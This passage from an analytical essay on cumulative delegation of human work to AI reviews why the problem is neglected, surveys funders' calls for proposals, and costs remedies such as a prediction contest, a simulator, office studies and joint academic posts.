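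This explanation doesn't assume that researchers avoid the argument because it is uncomfortable, and it probably accounts for much of the neglect. But it doesn't show that the neglect is justified, because people who reject an argument after reading a short summary haven't found out whether it is wrong. Another reader had a better reason for not working on the problem. He thought the concerns were important and didn't know how to refute them, but he had many ideas for technical alignment and none for gradual disempowerment. He planned to continue with alignment, which he thought was going well, and suggested that others consider working on disempowerment.

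### The exchange with Forethought

After Forethought launched, someone asked online whether it would develop plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A team member replied that the subject was in scope and that opinions within the team varied, but personally doubted its value compared with other work. They thought people would probably foresee the bad outcomes and prevent them, especially with AI to help. The likelier outcomes seemed to them more strange than bad, and the really bad ones seemed particularly hard to steer history away from.

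The questioner disagreed about neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives. Many people, including much of the AI safety community, evidently weren't seeing the problem coming. Foreseeing it wouldn't be enough, because each firm or country would still gain by continuing. The two were closer on tractability, which is how much progress more effort would bring. The questioner accepted that the problem might need a lot of work before it became tractable, but thought it important enough to deserve that work.

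The team member's position is coherent because it implies that research would rarely make a difference. For example, of 100 possible futures in which delegation becomes dangerous, people might fix the problem without help from research in 70 and be unable to fix it at all in 25, leaving only five in which research would matter. The questioner would expect research to matter in many more. Neither gave numbers, and hardly anyone has attempted the research that would show how often it would matter.

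### Whether people could act on good advice

The case for aligning single systems first depends on whether people advised by aligned AI would keep the power to act on its advice. Suppose an AI adviser truthfully tells a minister that her agency can no longer do its own work. Retraining the staff would take two years and double waiting times, and she faces an election in a year, so she may do nothing even though the advice is good.

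A sceptic would say that she or her predecessor could have asked the same question when the agency had approved only five changes and could have reversed them easily. That is a good answer if people ask early and are willing to give up some immediate benefit. Participants in the discussion of Davidson's notes pointed out that political leaders today regularly choose bad advisers even though better ones are available.

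People might also keep their positions but have little influence. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win but their work departs from human values, important work could drift from what people want even though people still do part of it.

The problem is harder when several parties must act together. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author on the original paper said his view depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined local governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The weaker side might also reject a complicated agreement for fear of later losing power under it.

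### Evidence that would change minds

Researchers could test a small version of the arms race with people. Groups of players, each with an AI adviser, would play a game in which everyone does best by disarming together but each player gains by arming alone. If agreements became more common and lasted longer as all the advisers improved, Christiano and Davidson would have a stronger case for putting alignment first. If better advisers mostly helped players exploit one another, alignment alone would look less adequate. The result would be better evidence about real governments if the players had something substantial to lose.

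Christiano said that an argument about the relative size of the risks would do the most to change his view, and he asked which multi/multi problems technical research could address. The most persuasive answer would be a worked example in which researchers find a group of well-aligned systems under which people lost influence despite good advice, then show that a technical change restored that influence.

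Researchers could also study real institutions that discover they have delegated too much, recording how many take the work back, how long it takes and what it costs. If most did so within a year or two, even while rivals continued to delegate, there would be less reason to worry about cumulative delegation. If regimes diverge, as Jedlička expects, researchers could compare countries in a similar way. A country that restricted delegation and stayed prosperous for decades would be strong evidence against the claim that competition forces everyone to hand over control. If countries with restrictions kept abandoning them to catch up, that claim would look much stronger.

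## Which obstacles funders and research groups could remove

Funders could do a good deal about the lack of anything to test, of a measure and of a home discipline. They can do little about the profit motive, because research grants don't change what a developer earns when customers hand over more decisions. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads and computing, doubling the present 10 to 25 full-time-equivalent researchers would cost $2–5 million a year, which is small by the standards of AI safety.

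Past programmes suggest that spending such a sum well is harder than finding it.

### What funders pay for now

Technical safety research relies heavily on one philanthropic funder. Among the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), while 10 credit the next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. The search covered a fixed list of funders and probably missed some acknowledgements, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

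Coefficient Giving has mostly funded other work. Arb Research names it as a funder of only one of the six multi-agent entries, the one on tools for testing groups of AI agents. Arb names other funders, including the Future of Life Institute and Google DeepMind, for the two entries closest to cumulative delegation.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a request for proposals that listed 21 research areas, none of them on delegation. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Its main concern was AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The agency with thirty obedient systems doesn't have that problem. The nearest area was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for it and advised undecided applicants to choose something else. It also said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and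 wasn't a ranking by importance.

Funders' bias toward work their evaluators can judge can sustain itself, because researchers propose what gets funded and nobody at the funder learns to judge anything else. A funder could interrupt this cycle by hiring one evaluator who understands both machine learning and public administration, at about the cost of one researcher.

Calls for proposals in 2026 came closer to the topic. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covered twelve areas and was motivated by the fear that a small group could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Longview worried about automation replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. Several of the areas overlap with cumulative delegation, including oversight of AI in government, monitoring how governments use AI, and research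 on states funded by AI income instead of their citizens' taxes.

A study of the agency would still have been an awkward fit. Longview wanted proposals tightly focused on extreme power concentration, but the agency's staff can lose influence without anyone else gaining it. Longview also wanted useful outputs "in months rather than years". A team could have promised an early result, such as the share of planted errors that staff catch in the first six months, and Longview was open to long projects and larger renewals. But the most important finding, whether staff can still take their work back after years of delegation, would come after a typical grant had ended.

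Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, cites Kulveit and colleagues in a question about whether some interventions preserve human agency instead of substituting for it. It suggests the kind of test Douglas proposed, which measures how well a person and an AI system work together. The agenda also includes questions about dangers that develop slowly among many AI agents, such as competitive drift and lock-in to a bad arrangement. But Schmidt Sciences excludes policy and governance, so applicants would have to present a study of a public agency as research on AI systems.

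The $10 million fund from Google DeepMind and its partners is a poor fit too. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the agents in a project should act for different people or organisations.

| Call | Size and length of a grant | Subject nearest to cumulative delegation | Main difficulty for a study of one agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000–5 million, with 6 months to 2 years for a single project | Conceptual work on AI risk | Focus on AI systems with unwanted goals |
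| Longview Philanthropy, 2026 | Typically $100,000–2 million a year for 6–18 months | Oversight of AI in government | Focus on power concentration, and a preference for quick results |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above, for 1–3 years | Preserving human agency | No policy or governance research |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Up to $1 million for 1–2 years | Simulated workflows across organisations | Focus on interactions between AI agents |

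Other money for AI and society goes to civic groups. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to organisations that train journalists, help colleges adopt AI and hold technology companies to account. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for governance work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six areas, including law, company policy and technical governance. A project that both alters an AI system and studies which official could cancel it falls between these programmes, and each funder could reasonably expect another to pay for it.

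### Simulators and studies inside organisations

A shared simulator would save each research team from building its own and make it easier for teams to check each other's results. One precedent is Concordia, software in which language models act out open-ended scenes. In 2024, 197 people entered a contest based on it without having to write their own simulator first. Google DeepMind and its partners list testbeds, including virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems, among their four priorities.

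For cumulative delegation, the simulated officials would have to gain and lose skills, retire, and train replacements over several simulated years. Four people could probably build a usable version in two years for $1.6 million. An academic group could apply to Schmidt Sciences, which also lends computing power and software engineers to the projects it supports. The simulator would help researchers find out which effects are worth looking for. It wouldn't show that real officials behave like simulated ones, so researchers would also need to study a real organisation.

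A city council or hospital group could host such a study together with a university. Suppose 20 offices, each with ten officials, introduce AI systems in random order, and three researchers follow them for three years. The researchers cost $1.8 million. If every office switches its system off for four separate weeks, the tests use 800 weeks of officials' time. At $1,500 a week, that costs the host at most $1.2 million, and less in practice because the officials still get through some of their cases. The whole study would cost about $3 million. Of the four calls in the table, only the larger Schmidt Sciences grants run long enough and clearly cover the cost.

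The closest precedent is a British government grant programme for "systemic" AI safety, which covers the institutions that use AI as well as the models. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported initial funding of £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million. More than 300 applicants sought grants of up to £200,000, and over 150 reviewers narrowed them to a shortlist of 82. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* names the 20 winners.

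Several of the projects concern relevant workplaces. One examines how automation affects operators' skills, and another assesses the risks of local governments using AI in decision-making. Others study language models in clinics and AI agents in judicial decisions. The UK AI Security Institute had also invited tools to track how society deploys AI, which could have produced something like a running total of delegation, but judging by their titles, none of the 20 projects will produce one.

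The announcement gives only the projects' plans for the next 12 months, so it is evidence of demand rather than success. There were about 15 applicants for every grant, which suggests that many researchers would like to do this kind of work. But £200,000 (about $260,000) pays for little more than one researcher for a year. In that time, a researcher can learn how a council uses a new system, but won't see what happens when the people who remember the old way of working retire. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said it would later invite bids for more substantial projects, which would suit research on cumulative delegation much better than the seed grants did.

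Even a well-funded study would have volunteer bias, because an agency that agrees to switch its systems off probably already worries about its staff's skills and so may recover more easily than most. Researchers could reduce this bias by paying hosts enough to attract less worried agencies, or by persuading a government to choose the offices. They would still learn little about a firm whose rivals have delegated everything.

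### Paying for competing measures

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, has shown that contests can attract researchers cheaply. In 2023 it gave $134,175 for a contest based on DeepMind's Melting Pot tests. It reports that 117 teams submitted 672 entries and competed for $10,000 in prizes, so the grant came to about $1,150 per team.

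The Concordia contest followed in 2024. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* lists about seven weeks for development and another $10,000 in prizes. Contestants also received $33,000 worth of computing, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, which describes building a research community as the main goal. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports the results. Of the 878 entries, only 15 did better than the organisers' strongest baseline agent. The agents had to find opportunities for mutual gain with varied partners in unfamiliar situations, and fell well short of doing so reliably.

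In both contests, the organisers supplied the scoring method and the contestants supplied the agents. A contest on cumulative delegation would have to reverse these roles, because the field lacks a scoring method. The organisers would then need a way to decide which contestant's method was best.

They could ask contestants for predictions. Each team would receive six months of records from the 20 offices and use its measure to predict $p_i$, the share of its normal work that office $i$ will complete in a week without AI. The agency would then switch the systems off and record the actual share, $r_i$. The team with the smallest average squared error would win:

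$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2$$

Suppose the contest has only two offices, which complete 70% and 20% of their work. A team that predicted 80% and 30% would have a mean squared error of 0.01, and a team that predicted 50% for both would have one of 0.065. A measure based on signatures would probably do badly. Because of Goodhart's law, the organisers would have to repeat the contest with new offices from time to time.

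Developing the measures would cost more than the contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave two researchers at the University of Michigan $347,424 for a project from 2024 to 2026 on how to measure cooperation among AI agents. Funding three rival teams at that level and running a $150,000 contest would cost about $1.2 million. The contest would also help teams win later grants. Schmidt Sciences warns that proposals for new benchmarks tend to fail without a credible argument that the benchmark measures the right thing, and a record of correct predictions would be a good argument.

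Smaller grants can produce useful work too. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes a junior researcher who developed a systematic way to measure the power of AI agents and tried it on a range of benchmarks. A similar method might measure people's power in a simulated office.

An agency could use the winning measure to find out which offices could resume their work, but not which decisions mattered most. A good measure for offices would also not be enough to measure a whole society.

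### Joint posts and fellowships

A funder could pay a university to appoint people to two departments at once. For the team that studied one agency together, this would mean three posts: one shared by computer science and political science, one by computer science and economics, and one by economics and political science. Funding all three for five years would cost $3 million. The university would have to agree beforehand that members of both departments would judge each person's promotion. Ideally, it would also agree beforehand to pay the salaries after the five years.

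Several cheaper arrangements have precedents. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £166,370 to add a first postdoctoral researcher to a new group at Oxford. It also gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to help start Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. By 2025 the laboratory had the equivalent of 8 full-time staff. At $200,000 per researcher, the grant would have paid for less than one person a year, so the laboratory must have had other funding. Even so, the laboratory is the clearest sign in the foundation's record that a modest grant can help create lasting capacity.

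A €172,000 grant to Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn led to a paper on how groups of learning agents come to cooperate. Arb Research lists the paper under "Aligning what?", one of the two entries closest to cumulative delegation. The list has only 13 items, so one grant this size can visibly enlarge the literature.

Young researchers seem willing to enter such a field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes a new fellowship for PhD students that attracted 150 applications. The foundation judged 30% of them, or about 45, relevant and of high quality. It accepted 16 people, eight of them with full funding, so nearly 30 good applicants went without a place. A fellowship in cumulative delegation could probably recruit some of them, though not all.

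Funders have also begun to pay people from outside computer science. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to find practical ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce people, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does this on a larger scale. Its first 60 projects include work in economics and cognitive science (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

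Longview's call included funding for individuals who wanted to move into the subject, and listed political scientists, economists, lawyers and technical AI researchers among the people Longview hoped to support. The funding could pay for a postdoctoral post or release a lecturer from teaching. Awards typically last around three months, though strong applicants can get up to a year. An economist could use three months to learn what an AI system's logs contain, but when she returned, her department would still judge her by its own field's journals.

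A joint post deals with that problem only at the university that creates it. If one of the three researchers applies for a job elsewhere, the hiring committee may again want a conventional economist. Three posts are too few to change this, but enough of them across enough universities eventually would, because their holders would sit on committees and review one another's papers.

### Company records and the profit motive

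Funders could pay for negotiated access to developers' records. One arrangement would let approved researchers run their analyses on a company's computers and take away only totals. They could count, for example, how many agencies had let an AI system make a decision without review, and track how that number changed over two years. Two researchers and a privacy engineer would cost $600,000 for a year. The negotiations might take more than a year, and the company could still refuse.

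Existing partnerships mostly offer researchers money and the use of models. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, with further support from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees credits to run leading developers' models. Neither arrangement gives researchers a record of what customers have delegated. *Who's in Charge?* is a better precedent because a university researcher co-wrote it, but it covered only a consumer product.

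Customers can get some of the records more easily. A ministry buying an AI system can insist on complete logs and the right to share them with researchers. These terms are easy to get before the ministry signs and may be impossible to get afterwards, especially once its staff depend on the product. Longview's priorities included research on purchasing rules, and on treating chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as official documents that governments must keep. A legislature could then require these terms in every public body's AI contracts. Researchers would still lack private firms' records and the totals across customers that only developers can see.

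Access to records would help people study the profit motive but wouldn't weaken it. Weakening it would take a law, such as one requiring people to make a minimum share of decisions, or buyers who refused to pay for systems their staff couldn't replace.

Philanthropy is nonetheless well suited to research that developers have little reason to do. Google DeepMind and its partners ask applicants to identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Cumulative delegation clearly meets this criterion. The partners also let companies join projects but not lead them. Even so, a developer that helps to choose projects has an interest in their results, since a study might conclude that customers should stop buying after the fifth system. Such a study should have at least one funder that doesn't sell AI systems.

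Gifts from developers don't necessarily offset their incentives. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations and another $9.5 million for organisations that use AI in their work. The $50 million total would pay 25 delegation researchers for ten years. The community groups may well do more good with the money, but the $9.5 million that promotes the use of AI probably increases delegation.

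Research can make a law easier to pass, even though most of these grants can't pay to campaign for it. If a contest showed that an outsider could predict which offices had lost the ability to do their own work, a developer could no longer say that nobody knows how to measure that loss. Google DeepMind and its partners prohibit lobbying in the projects they fund, and Schmidt Sciences excludes policy work, so someone else would have to take the result to legislators.

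### Which obstacle should go first

The estimates for all five remedies add up to $9.4 million. Spread over five years, this is just under $2 million a year.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Rough cost | Time | What money alone can't supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure of success | Three rival teams and a contest | $1.2 million | 2 years | Agreement on which decisions matter most |
| Nothing to test | Shared simulator | $1.6 million | 2 years | Evidence that it resembles real institutions |
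| Nothing to test | Study of 20 offices | $3 million | 3 years | A willing organisation |
| No home discipline | Three joint posts | $3 million | 5 years | Departments that will promote the researchers |
| Profit motive | Access to company records | $0.6 million | 1 year or more | The company's consent, and any change in its incentives |

The measure should come first because the other remedies depend on it. A simulator has to calculate it, and a study has to record it from the first day. Researchers who negotiate with a developer need to know which records to ask for. People in joint posts need results that both their departments can compare with earlier work. A measure would also help researchers who think the neglect is justified, since it could show that most offices recover easily.

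Nobody can check a measure without an organisation to try it on, so a funder should pay for the first contest and the first study of offices together. The researchers could start with rough measures, such as the share of planted errors that staff catch, and replace them when the contest produces better ones. A small group needn't wait for the full $3 million. Two people could test one office for six months for $200,000, which is within the range of most of the calls above if they present the project carefully.

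The Cooperative AI Foundation's experience supports starting with a specific request for research. In 2024 it received about 350 grant applications and funded three, at a total cost of £657,000. It could have funded more, since it ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve and its policy required only about £150,000. It responded by describing more precisely what it wanted, asking only the best applicants for full proposals, and adding early-career grants. By July 2025 it had made at least five grants that year.

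The foundation's success rate of less than 1% may partly reflect unusually strict judges, since the UK AI Security Institute funded about 7% of applicants in both of its programmes. But a funder that announced $10 million for cumulative delegation should still probably expect many applications and few good ones, because applicants would have no established measure to improve and no shared data to analyse. Spending $1.2 million on measures first would give applicants both.

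Results could take years, and the funder would need to stay committed for that long. CAIF made its first grants in 2021, but Tilli (2025) wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of its research projects had not finished and that it was too early to judge their long-term impact. CAIF depends on a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures, which provided nearly all of its income in 2024. If one or two organisations paid for most of the work on cumulative delegation, a change of priorities at either could end a study just before its most important years.

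The study of offices has the tightest deadline. Researchers can build a simulator or create a joint post in any year, but to get a baseline, they must measure what an office's staff do without AI before the office delegates that work.
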